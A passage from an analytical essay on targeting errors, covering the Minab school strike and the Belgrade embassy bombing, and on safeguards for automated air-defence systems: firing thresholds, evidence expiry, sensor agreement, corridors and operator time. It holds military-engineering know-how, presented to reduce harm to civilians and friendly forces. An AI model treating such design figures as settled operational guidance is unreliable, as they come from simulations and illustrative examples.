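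Next, a named officer approves the target after seeing the date of the evidence and any unresolved objections. Just before launch, the crew or the software checks that the approval still stands and that nobody has changed the record since. For cruise missiles, the check can continue after launch. A Tomahawk flying at about 880 kilometres per hour takes more than an hour to cover 1,000 kilometres, and newer versions can receive new instructions in flight.

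Re-checking the records is a large but manageable job. If a review takes two hours, 50 analysts working ten-hour days can check 1,000 records in four days. Complicated sites would take longer, but analysts have time for this work in peacetime and can repeat it every year.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. There is more public evidence about an out-of-date record in this strike than in any other recent one, though the attackers did not harm their own side.

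The evidence varies in quality. Anyone can check the commercial satellite images. Weapons analysts identified fragments at the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Almost everything reported about what happened inside the American military comes from unnamed officials. They spoke mainly to CNN, which reported in July, and to Bloomberg, whose investigation the Los Angeles Times published in September as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Many other outlets repeated these two reports, but that does not confirm them further.

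In 2013 the school building and a Revolutionary Guards base stood in one compound. By 2016 satellite images showed a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school, Straight Arrow News reports. Bloomberg dated the completion of the walls and entrances to 2017, and found brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings in a 2018 image. The school also had its own website, and Reuters examined archived copies of it for *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*, published in The Straits Times.

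According to officials, an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database continued to list the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

The age of the planners' images is less clear. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that The New York Times found the planners had used images about seven years old in which the school did not appear. Commercial images from 2019, seven years before the strike, already showed the walls and the pitch. Either the planners' images were older than that, which a newer image would correct, or whoever looked at them did not recognise a school, which calls for a second person to look.

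CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. Aydogan (2026) reports in a summary that analysts had updated records of mobile and more threatening targets first and had not reached many fixed sites. This order makes sense if the main danger is that the target has moved, but it delays checks on the sites where a change of use has had the longest time to go unnoticed. A better order would also depend on how many civilians might be at each site if its label were wrong.

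*US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Consortium News, 2026) reports that three people told CNN the platform for preparing targets had alerts that intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". Two of them said that senior commanders went ahead despite the alerts out of "expediency", to avoid delaying the target lists, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The White House neither confirmed nor denied CNN's report.

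American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, prepared the target lists using Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff choose and coordinate targets. Officials told Bloomberg that it cut much of the preparation from hours to minutes, and that the school, still under its old label, was a recommended target for the first day.

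The officials also said that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody has explained why. If they did expect this, they treated a missing warning as evidence that the record was sound, much as the crew of *Gettysburg* treated a missing IFF reply as evidence of a threat.

This account is hard to reconcile with CNN's. In one, commanders ignored warnings, while in the other, staff waited for warnings that never came. Both could be true if the alerts appeared in the target database and Maven did not pass them on, but no public source says whether Maven passed them on. If the alerts were lost between the two systems, the fix is to send the warning along with the record, but if the commanders saw them, better software would not have helped.

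A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for data quality or for detecting faulty intelligence, and that nothing pointed to an error in its software. Two people who knew the contracts agreed that the government was responsible for data quality, but said that users of such tools often come to expect more than the contract covers. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and marks inconsistencies. One unnamed person said it has already caught some. Palantir's answer settles who was contractually responsible, but if this function could have been built earlier, the product may still have been inadequate for the way Centcom used it.

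A check by the Pentagon teams that map the civilians around a target might also have found the school. The Pentagon built up these teams, which suggest less dangerous ways to strike, after an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut them by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, officials told Bloomberg, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Centcom later refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign, Straight Arrow News reported, citing ProPublica.

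None of these advisers reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners chose not to involve them. Such a review was customary but not required. The officials did not know whether a review would have raised doubts. A close look probably would have, since the school operated openly, but one adviser could not have looked closely at 1,000 sites.

The death toll is disputed. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, while Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva reported 150 students killed. In early April the prosecutor in Minab gave a total of 156, which Amnesty International also uses. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks that total down as 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Bloomberg counts more than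 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. The prosecutor's count is the most detailed, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that there was still no complete list of the dead.

The Pentagon had still not published its findings on the Iran school strike in late November 2026, according to Wattan News Agency's *أسرار حرب إيران.. ماذا يخفي البنتاغون عن العالم؟*, which summarises an article in The Atlantic. In March, The New York Times (2026) had reported a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible. Members of Congress say that the general in charge submitted a first version in April and that Centcom has held it since, Egypt Independent reports. In October, Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until at least after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, while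 a Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. A bill in the House of Representatives would give the Pentagon 30 days after completion to send the report to the armed services committee. The deadline would have little effect if the Pentagon could keep calling the investigation unfinished.

### The embassy in Belgrade

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists and injured at least 20 people. The official American explanation comes mainly from a presentation that Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering gave the Chinese government in June 1999 and from CIA director George Tenet's testimony to Congress in July.

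The CIA had meant to propose the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency, about 300 metres from the embassy. An officer had the agency's street address but not its coordinates, so he estimated the position from addresses on parallel streets. This method, which Tenet called severely flawed, gave the embassy's location instead.

The reviews should have caught the mistake, but the embassy had moved in 1996 and the military and intelligence databases did not have its new address. Reviewers compared the target with those databases and found no conflict. American officials had visited the new embassy several times, but nobody had entered its address in the databases. One intelligence officer suspected that the building was not the procurement agency and told colleagues so by telephone, but nobody took it off the target list in time.

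China has never accepted this explanation. In October 1999 the British newspaper The Observer and the Danish newspaper Politiken, citing unnamed officials, reported that NATO had bombed the embassy on purpose. The American government denied it. In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and disciplined six others. If the attack was deliberate, the case is not evidence about database errors. But the official account is detailed and embarrassed the agencies that gave it, which is some reason to believe it.

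In Belgrade, planners attached a valid target to the wrong building, and a check against an out-of-date list of protected sites did not catch the mistake. But at Minab the coordinates seem to have been right, so reading them back would only have confirmed them. The table compares the two cases step by step.

| Step | Belgrade, 1999 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New imagery | Images showed no flags or seals that would mark an embassy | Images showed walls, a separate entrance and play markings by 2018 |
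| Current use | American diplomats knew the new address | The school had a website |
| Neighbouring civilian buildings | Databases lacked the embassy's new address | No civilian-harm adviser looked at the site |
| Sign-off | Reviewers relied on databases with the same gap | Commanders reportedly set warnings aside |
| Last check | One officer's doubts did not reach the commanders | No public account describes a last check |

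In both cases somebody in the American government had the correct information, but it was not in the database that planners used. To address this after Belgrade, Defense Secretary William Cohen announced on 10 May 1999 that the State Department would report embassy moves to the intelligence agencies and that the Pentagon would set new rules for keeping its no-strike databases current. A rule about embassies would not have covered a school that had taken over part of a base.

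Automation increased the speed and volume of targeting. The embassy got onto the strike list through the only target the CIA proposed in the whole 1999 campaign, so its reviewers had time to check it but did so poorly. In 2026 planners needed more than 1,000 targets for one day, and software could produce lists far faster than people could check the records behind them. Some staff also seem to have assumed that the software was doing the checking.

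But automation also improved the detection of outdated records. In 1999, no database flagged its entry for the embassy as out of date. If CNN's sources are right, the platform used in 2026 did give such warnings, and commanders decided not to act on them.

### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Under Article 52, if they doubt whether a school is being used for military purposes, they must presume that it is not. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the protocol, but most lawyers regard the duties to verify and to cancel as customary law, which binds all states.

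Much depends on the word "feasible", which governments usually take to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. Centcom could argue that it had too few analysts to review every record and rightly began with the targets that threatened its own forces. But the United States and Israel chose the date of the attack, and the fence had been visible for about ten years. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. That conclusion is persuasive for a fixed site, unless the Pentagon can show that it decided to attack too suddenly for any review.

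A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 campaign for the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia described the duty to verify targets as high but not absolute. It said a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets. On this view, a commander cannot use a faulty database to excuse a strike if he was responsible for the system that failed to correct it.

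The duty to cancel is weak in practice because the people who can cancel a strike may not know what others have noticed. The change at Minab was apparent to an analyst in 2019, but it may never have become apparent to the people who could cancel the strike in 2026. A warning on the target record reduces this problem, because a commander who has read that the intelligence needs checking can no longer say that he had no reason for doubt, even if the warning does not mention a school.

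Breaking the duty to verify is not automatically a crime. The tribunal's committee recommended no investigation of the Belgrade bombing, because the aircrew and senior commanders had acted on wrong information from another agency. But Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that in September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission found that the American failure at Minab "went beyond negligence". The mission saw reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The finding is not binding. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN council that received it and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

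### Should a warning block the strike?

When a record is old, a system can either warn the commander and leave the decision to him, or refuse the target until somebody has reviewed it. In the second case the record has an expiry time, the age after which the system must stop using it.

Advocates of warnings can point out that age alone is weak evidence of error. A tunnel in a mountain is probably still a tunnel after ten years, and the commander may know things about a site that are not in the database. If missiles are about to leave a site whose record expired last month, a system that requires a review may lead to the deaths of his own troops, just as sailors died in 1987 because *Stark* did not fire its weapons. He is also legally responsible for the strike, and responsibility is harder to assign if software makes part of the decision.

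Blocks can also lead to false records. If each target needs a review date from the past year and 800 lack one on the eve of a war, tired analysts may enter dates without looking at the sites, making the records appear more reliable than before.

The case for blocking begins with the same 800 records. Suppose that 8 of them have the wrong label. A commander who dismisses a warning will be right 99 times in 100, so he soon learns to dismiss them all, including those for the 8 mislabeled targets, one of which may be a school. Warnings are therefore least effective when there are many old records and little time, which is also when mistakes are most likely.

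No public study seems to have compared warnings and blocks in military targeting, but hospitals have tried both. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of the safety alerts in prescribing software. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an almost complete block on prescribing two drugs that are dangerous together. Doctors dropped the order for the second drug in 57 percent of cases, against 13.5 percent in the comparison group. A block seems to change behaviour far more than a warning does, but the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

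For fixed targets in a planned attack, the stronger argument is for the block. The site will still be there next week, and analysts can review its record years before anyone needs it. The block therefore mostly burdens a command that neglected its records in peacetime. On the first day of a war, a commander whose system has blocked 50 of 1,000 targets can still strike the other 950. The argument is much weaker when an attack from the site is imminent.

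A workable rule would block every expired record by default. A senior officer could override the block for one target at a time, but not for a whole list, and would have to give their name and a reason. An imminent attack from the site would count as a reason, but delay to the list would not. If there is positive evidence of civilian use, such as the analyst's 2019 note, the system should block any override until somebody has looked at the site again, because the law then requires more than a commander's impression.

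At Minab, the block on old records would have been the one that mattered, because the analyst's note was in a system that could not have triggered anything. The block would have worked only if it had led to a real review. To make it harder to enter a false date, the software can take the evidence date from the new image instead of letting an analyst type it in. It can also require a second analyst to describe what the image shows without seeing the old label.

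## Setting the conditions for automatic action

A target list can wait for a review, but a system that defends a ship or a base against moving objects may have only seconds, so its designer has to decide in advance what must be true before it may fire. The main conditions are an expiry time for each piece of evidence, agreement between independent sensors, a minimum probability that the object is hostile, zones where the system may not fire, and a rule to hold fire when data are missing. Most of these conditions also let some real threats through, so the designer needs a way to compare the harm of missing a threat with the harm of firing on something that isn't one.

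### How sure the system has to be

Let p be the probability that an object is hostile, F the cost of hitting a friend and M the cost of letting a threat through. If the system fires, it hits a friend with probability 1 − p, so firing costs (1 − p) × F on average. If it holds fire, it lets a threat through with probability p, which costs p × M on average. Firing is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × F < p × M

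which rearranges to

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If hitting a friend is nine times as bad as letting a threat through, the system should fire only if the probability that the target is a threat is above 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.9. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5.

M, the loss from waiting, shrinks if the defence will get another chance to stop the threat. If a second battery further back would stop four of every five threats, M falls to a fifth of its value and the threshold rises from 0.9 to 9 ÷ 9.2, or about 0.98. The formula compares only firing now with never firing. When there is time for another radar sweep or a radio call, using that time is usually better than either.

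Estimating p is harder, because p depends on the traffic as well as the object. In the earlier IFF example, with 95 friendly and 5 hostile tracks, a silent track had a 51 percent chance of being hostile, so a system with a threshold of 0.9 must hold fire. In a heavy attack with 50 tracks of each kind, the chance is 95 percent, and the system may fire on the same evidence.

The Patriot faced a far more lopsided mix in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days, among some 41,000 coalition sorties, and called this a 4,000-to-1 ratio of friend to enemy. A probability of 0.9 that an object is hostile means odds of 9 to 1. If the odds start at 4,000 to 1 against, reaching that probability requires evidence 36,000 times as likely to come from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. That figure overstates the difficulty, since most aircraft look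 nothing like a ballistic missile on radar. Even so, a test that wrongly flagged only one friendly sortie in a thousand would flag 41 sorties, compared with nine real missiles.

Friendly fire made up 18 percent of Patriot engagements in that war, which is consistent with two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called the rate unacceptable. If a system fires only when the correctly calculated probability that a target is hostile exceeds 0.9, fewer than one in ten of its targets should be friendly in the long run. Eleven cases are too few to show that the Patriot's rules amounted to a lower threshold, but any command can compare the share of friendly targets in its exercises with its own threshold.

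A threshold also fails if the software's probabilities are wrong. If only seven in ten of the tracks the software scores at 0.9 are hostile, it will hit friends three times as often as the commander accepted. Still, choosing F and M forces someone to state a trade-off that would otherwise stay hidden in the classification rules, as it did when the Patriot's broad definition of an anti-radiation missile covered a landing Tornado.

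### Expiry times

An expiry time stops a system from using evidence beyond a certain age. One way to choose it is to divide a tolerable distance by a speed. *Decision Age* (Monzon Baeza, 2026) does this for a simulated harbour defence. If the guards must react before a boat at 30 knots covers 100 metres, their evidence may be at most about 6.5 seconds old. Similarly, if a system extrapolates the position of a fighter that turns at 3 g, the fighter can leave the 340-metre matching gate in the earlier example after about 4.8 seconds, so an expiry time of 5 seconds is slightly too long.

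This suits positions. An identity label should instead lapse when its track breaks or crosses another one.

Approvals need to expire too, or a permission to attack one object may still be valid when another has taken its place. The Department of Defense directive of 2023 requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that an autonomous weapon will complete an attack within a time and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must stop or get further input from the operator. Scharre (2023) points out that the original version limited only the time. Adding the area makes sense, since a fast weapon can travel far from its intended target before its time runs out. The clause gives no numbers, so a designer has to calculate them.

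The main objection to expiry times is that they discard good evidence. Most objects do not turn at 3 g just after the last radar sweep, but a strict limit is set as if any of them might. A designer can reduce this loss by letting an expired position start a new search instead of simply cancelling the action.

Strict time limits can also hide the reason for a refusal. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) studies an emergency vehicle that asks a traffic light for priority. The light's controller grants the request only if recent evidence shows that nobody has tampered with its own software, and if it can decide before the vehicle arrives. Suppose the vehicle is 10 seconds away, the evidence expires after 10 seconds, and the decision takes 12 seconds. The controller collected its evidence before the request, so the evidence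 is more than 12 seconds old when it decides. The log therefore records "stale" and never "late". Engineers reading it would collect evidence more often, which would not fix the slow decision. In a weapon system, the log should record both failures whenever both occur.

### Agreement between sensors

Requiring sensors to agree reduces mistakes because independent errors rarely coincide. Suppose each of three sensors recognises 90 percent of real threats and mistakes 1 percent of friends for threats.

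| Rule for firing | Threats recognised | Friends mistaken for threats |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 90% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 3% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 0.03% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.0001% |

A system that requires two of three sensors to agree mistakes fewer friends for threats and misses fewer threats than one that relies on a single sensor. Requiring all three to agree almost eliminates mistakes about friends, but the system then misses more than a quarter of the threats.

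The last column is only correct if the sensors fail independently. If a shared fault, such as a wrong heading, makes all three misidentify the same friend in one case out of 200, even the strictest rule fails 0.5 percent of the time. The two-of-three rule then fails almost 18 times as often as the table indicates. Adding a fourth sensor with the same wrong heading would not help.

The mistake does more damage when it determines whether the system crosses its threshold. In the earlier example, a track that was silent on both IFF and the data link had a 91 percent probability of being hostile, just above the 90 percent threshold, assuming that the two kinds of message fail independently. If one computer fault also loses both messages for one friend in a hundred, the probability falls to 78 percent. A system that still assumes independence would calculate 91 percent and fire.

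Before counting sensors, a designer should check whether they share a clock, power supply, position reference, computer or radio link. Two radars from different manufacturers may have less in common than a radar and a camera that send their reports through one processor.

Agreement also takes time, because the system has to wait for the slowest sensor that the rule requires. Monzon Baeza calculates how much. If n sensors each report at the same interval but at unrelated moments, and the rule requires k of them, then on average

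age of the oldest required reading = delay + interval × k ÷ (n + 1)

With six sensors that each report every 10 seconds after a 1-second delay, the system waits an average of 2.4 seconds if any one sensor is enough, 5.3 seconds if three must agree and 9.6 seconds if all six must. An object moving at 250 metres per second travels 1.8 kilometres farther under the all-six rule than under the any-one rule before the system can act.

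His paper concludes that adding sensors makes automatic decisions rely on older data. By his own formula, this is true only if the rule requires more sensors as more are added. Going from four out of five to five out of six raises the average age in the example from 7.7 seconds to 8.1. If the rule always requires two sensors, going from two to six cuts the average age from 7.7 seconds to 3.9, because the system can use whichever two reported last.

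One simulated harbour defence had six different sensors, including a radar, two cameras and a patrol drone, and its evidence could be no more than 6.49 seconds old. The evidence always met this limit when the rule required four or fewer sensors to agree, but it was too old 14 percent of the time when five had to agree and 62 percent when all six did. Under the five-sensor rule, the intervals between readings accounted for 45 percent of the evidence's age, the agreement rule itself for 42 percent and the communication links for only 13 percent, so faster links would have helped little. That result depends on the simulation's short link delays. When the delays were ten times longer, the links accounted for 48 percent of the age, although the agreement rule still accounted for 34 percent.

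Switching off one of the cameras left only five sensors, so the five-sensor rule needed all of them, and evidence exceeded the limit 62 percent of the time instead of 14 percent. The two cameras together had been the slowest required source in only about 2 percent of decisions, but they had let the system do without a slower sensor. A rule that requires every sensor can never fire once one is lost. A designer has to decide beforehand whether, after losing a sensor, the system will require fewer sensors, ask a person or stop.

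### Zones and corridors

A no-fire zone is an area where the system may not attack, whatever its sensors report. A corridor is a strip of airspace, usually with fixed heights and times, through which friendly aircraft return. The Tornado shot down by a Patriot in 2003 was flying home on a predictable route. After the Patriot losses that year, the Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors as well as repairs to IFF. It was right to recommend both, because a corridor protects an aircraft whose transponder has failed.

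A corridor protects an aircraft only if the radar places the aircraft inside it. In the earlier error budget, the radar's random error at 20 kilometres was 116 metres, and a 1-degree heading error added an offset of 350 metres. Twice the random error plus the offset is about 580 metres, so the protected corridor should extend at least that far beyond each side of the corridor that pilots fly. No reasonable width would have protected Flight PS752, because the launcher's heading error was too large.

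Pilots may also be unable to use the corridor. A damaged aircraft or one short of fuel takes the shortest way home. A carrier may keep its jets in the air longer than planned, as happened before *Gettysburg* fired, and every ship and battery then needs the corridor's new times. An outdated corridor file can be worse than none if the crew treats everything outside it as hostile.

An enemy can also enter a corridor, so a rule that ignored every object inside would leave a gap in the defence. Inside the corridor, the system should lose only its permission to fire by itself. It can still track objects there, warn the crew and let a person decide whether to fire.

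According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the danger of friendly fire was the main constraint on using fighters and air-defence missiles in the same area. Separating them into zones avoids that danger but leaves each area with only one kind of defence. Better identification would let fighters and missiles work together, so zones are partly a substitute for reliable IFF.

### Holding fire when data are missing

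A rule to hold fire whenever information is missing cannot apply to the IFF reply. A hostile aircraft never gives a valid reply, so a system that held fire at every missing reply would never fire.

When a ship's IFF is down, the software should stop counting an aircraft's silence as a sign of a threat. The system therefore needs regular proof that its IFF works, such as replies from a friendly aircraft whose position it already has. A missing flight schedule or corridor file needs the same treatment, because an aircraft's absence from a list that never arrived is not evidence of a threat.

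Engineers call a system fail-safe if a fault leaves it in its least harmful state. A railway signal that loses power can stop the trains, but an air-defence battery has no such harmless state. At Dhahran, clock drift in effect made a Patriot battery hold fire, and 28 soldiers died. The crew did not know anything was wrong. As well as holding fire by default, the system therefore has to alert the crew, show which data are missing and pass the decision to a person, who may have other evidence.

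### The simulation by Borghoff and colleagues

In *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026) built several of these conditions into one simulated defence of a 400-by-400-metre stretch of coast. Two small drones hover at 12 and 20 metres, and a ground vehicle waits near the shore. An intruding drone flies in from the sea at 6 metres per second. The vehicles run PX4, a real autopilot program. A simulator generates radar, radio receiver, microphone and camera readings from the intruder's true position, and sometimes leaves out a detection.

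The software acts only if the evidence passes a series of steps, and each result expires.

| Step | Condition | The result expires after |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | One sensor reports a possible drone | 4 s |
| Candidate | Radar and radio receiver agree within 3 s | 4 s |
| Confirmed threat | The camera confirms the candidate within 3 s | 10 s |
| Approval | A supervisor authorises action against this target | 15 s |
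| Mission | Threat and approval are valid at the same moment | 10 s |

When a mission forms, the software sends the nearest drone to intercept and the ground vehicle to observe. The team chose the expiry times itself. The 3-second limits are fusion windows, which set the longest gap allowed between observations that the software combines.

With all sensors working and immediate approval, a mission formed in all 20 runs, on average 12.2 seconds after the first detection. Most of the delay arose because the rules required a radar detection, and the radar detected the intruder about 11 seconds after the microphone did.

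The team then tried to make the software act when it should not, in three sets of 20 runs. In one set, the radio receiver labelled the intruder as civilian traffic, and no candidate formed. In another, the camera's confirmation arrived too late. Every run produced both a candidate and a confirmation, but the software never combined them, so no mission formed. In the third set, the supervisor refused and no mission formed, although the software confirmed the threat about 43 times per run. With no failures in 20 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 16 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

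Another test varied how long the supervisor took to approve. Missions formed in all 20 runs when the approval came 0, 5 or 10 seconds after the first confirmed threat, and in none when it came at 20 seconds. The intruder crossed the camera's view in about 8.5 seconds and the last confirmation remained valid for another 10, so after about 18.5 seconds there was no valid threat left to approve.

The software worked as intended, since a late approval should not make expired evidence valid again. But an engineer who sets the expiry time also limits how long a person may think. For the software to accept an approval after 20 seconds, the confirmation would have to stay valid for at least 11.5 seconds. The simulated drone would move 69 metres in that time, while a jet at 250 metres per second would move almost 2.9 kilometres. For fast objects, a longer expiry time is a poor way to give people more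 time. Keeping a camera on the object works better, because each new confirmation restarts the expiry period.

### Faults that appeared when the system ran

Borghoff and colleagues had published the design before running it, and running it exposed several faults. One was that the software gave combined results too recent a timestamp. A single sensor's interpretation kept the time of the original observation, but a candidate or confirmed threat received the time at which the software produced it. A threat based on a camera observation that was already 2 seconds old therefore stayed valid for a full 10 seconds, until the observation was 12 seconds old. Giving each combined result the time of its oldest supporting observation would fix this, but the team left the fault in place because correcting it would have changed all their measurements.

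The fault also undermined an attempt to make the conditions stricter. When the team cut the first fusion window from 4 seconds to 0.5, fewer candidates formed, and camera observations queued until there was a candidate to join. The next step therefore used older evidence, and the software was still confirming threats about 1.8 seconds after the camera last observed the intruder, compared with 0.15 seconds with the 4-second window.

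Each vehicle also had a safety board, a separate program that could veto commands if the vehicle came too close to an obstacle, tilted too far or ran low on battery. It treated sensor readings older than 2 seconds as stale. When the team held the board's clock at zero, the board could not confirm that any reading was fresh. It vetoed every command in all ten runs and the vehicle never moved, although its sensors were working. The same would happen to every vehicle that used that clock. In an early version, a mismatch between two clocks had grounded the whole fleet in the same way.

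A clock frozen at a plausible time caused the opposite fault. In a separate test of the board with a 5-second limit, the board flagged dead sensors after about 5 seconds when the clock was running. When the clock was frozen, the board did not flag them in any of ten runs and kept using their last readings. A fresh reading of an obstacle 5 metres away still triggered the veto, because that check does not use the time. The team recommends an independent timer on the safety board. A designer could also compare two clocks, since a frozen clock soon differs from a running one.

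The most important result was that the veto needed to be enforced outside the program that steered the vehicle. At first the board sent its verdict to that program, which was supposed to obey it. The team then altered the program so that it steered towards a building and ignored the veto. The drone hit the building in all ten runs, at almost 5 metres per second. When the team kept the same board and limits but put a separate gate between the steering program and the autopilot, which forwarded a command only if the board had approved it, the drone stopped about 6 metres short in all ten runs.

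For a weapon, this means that a separate device on the path to the launcher should repeat the firing software's expiry, zone and probability checks, using its own clock and, where possible, its own position source. Such a device cannot correct bad evidence. When the team fed the simulated system false but consistent observations from three sensors, the software confirmed a nonexistent threat in all ten runs, and only the supervisor's refusal prevented a mission.

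In one accident, a defence system's own software made two of its drones collide. The software issued a new mission each time it reconfirmed the threat, and because it recognised duplicates by mission number, it treated every repeat as a new task. As the intruder moved, the nearest defender alternated between the two drones, so the software sent both to the same point. Each drone's only obstacle sensor pointed straight ahead, so the safety boards did not detect the other drone approaching. The team fixed the fault by assigning each target only once.

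A simulation like this can test whether the rules work as their designers wrote them, but not how often a real camera mistakes a friendly drone for a hostile one, because the simulator generated the readings from the true state of the scene. The scene had one intruder and no friendly aircraft coming in from the sea, so it never tested the mistake that matters most here, treating a friendly aircraft as hostile. A script played the supervisor, so the simulation did not test how people decide under pressure. The safety boards ran on the same computer as everything else, so a failure of that computer would have disabled them too. Showing that the veto is physically independent requires separate hardware. The team acknowledges most of these limits and treats the simulation as a step before hardware and field trials.

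### Do strict conditions let real attacks through?

Conditions meant to protect friendly forces can also keep a system from responding to an attacker. In the simulation, when the intruder came from two directions outside the fixed camera's view, radar and the radio receiver detected it in all 40 runs. The system never responded because its rules also required detection by the camera.

US officials give this worry considerable weight. An unpublished Pentagon targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, says that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told the reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. In a September 2026 memo on counter-drone weapons, Defense Secretary Hegseth told commanders to weigh the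 risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapons. The memo speeds up approvals for fielding but does not change the rules on use (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). Hegseth reissued it as a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

M should include the risk of delay. A commander who expects a missile to sink his ship should set M high, which lowers the threshold for firing. If M is nine times F, the system may fire when the probability p reaches 0.1. Raising M is better than dropping the conditions, because p must still come from fresh, correctly placed and independent evidence.

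Some conditions also weaken the defence very little. In the example with 95 friendly and 5 hostile tracks, a rule that allows fire only at tracks silent on both IFF and the data link cuts the expected number of friends at risk from 4.75 to about 0.5. It still allows fire at all the hostile aircraft, because they answer on neither. Requiring two sensors out of three can catch more threats than relying on one. An all-sensor rule or a wide corridor weakens the defence much more, and the commander should know by how much before accepting it. In the coastal simulation, the loss came from the direction in which the camera pointed, and a second camera or one that turns would have reduced it.

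The objection is strongest in a mass attack, when many missiles arrive within a minute and no crew can examine each one. The Defense Science Board accepted that crews would need the Patriot's largely automatic procedure in such an attack, but criticized its use in a war with nine missile engagements in 30 days. The American directive similarly waives a special senior review for supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, but it still requires these systems to keep attacks within an intended time and area.

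A designer can therefore provide two sets of conditions. The Patriot already has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, according to a former air-defence officer's essay published by CNAS (2017), a Washington research institute. The stricter set should be the normal one, and a commander should be able to switch to the looser one when a mass attack begins. The looser set should expire after a fixed time, perhaps 15 minutes, unless the commander renews it, because friendly aircraft are often in the most danger just after an attack, when they fly home past crews who are still expecting missiles.

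## Giving a person time and information to refuse

A Patriot operator has to approve each launch in semi-automatic mode but can only stop a launch in automatic mode. In either mode, the operator can protect friendly forces only with enough time to check the target, information that the software has not already filtered, the authority to refuse, and a control that stops the weapon.

### The operator's time budget

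The time left for a person is the threat's flight time minus everything the machines need:

time to decide = distance ÷ speed − interceptor's flight time − delays

A missile that flies at 300 metres per second and appears on radar 30 kilometres away arrives in 100 seconds. If the interceptor needs 30 seconds to reach it and the delays add up to 20, the operator has 50 seconds to decide. With a radar that sweeps every 8 seconds, confirming the track takes about 16 of the 20 seconds of delay, which leaves 4 for processing, the data link, the display and the launch.

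| Situation | Threat's flight time | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Missile at 300 m/s, seen at 30 km | 100 s | 50 s |
| The same missile, with 40 s of delays | 100 s | 30 s |
| The same missile, seen at 20 km | 67 s | 17 s |
| Missile at 600 m/s, seen at 30 km | 50 s | 0 s |
| Large drone at 50 m/s, seen at 30 km | 600 s | 550 s |
| Small drone at 50 m/s, seen at 3 km (10 s interceptor) | 60 s | 30 s |

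Doubling the missile's speed halves its flight time but leaves the operator none of the original 50 seconds, because the machines take as long as before. In the basic case, a rule that interceptions must happen at least 6 kilometres away shortens the operator's time by 20 seconds.

Whether 50 seconds is enough depends on what the operator has to do. An operator might need 5 seconds to notice the alert, 10 to read the track's height, speed and recent path, 20 to check a second source, and 5 to decide and press a button. At 40 seconds in total, one operator can properly check one missile. If two arrive together, the operator needs 80 seconds. In a raid of ten, the operator has 5 seconds per missile, which is only enough to notice each alert. A designer can use the same calculation to find the size of attack at which human approval becomes a formality.

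The designer should measure real crews' response times, including those of slow crews, rather than assume them. If crews take 40 seconds on average but one in ten takes more than a minute, a 50-second allowance is too short at least one time in ten. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how new software on the Boeing 737 Max contributed to two crashes and a near-crash. The NTSB determined that on all three flights the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed when it classified the hazard.

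### Information from outside the software

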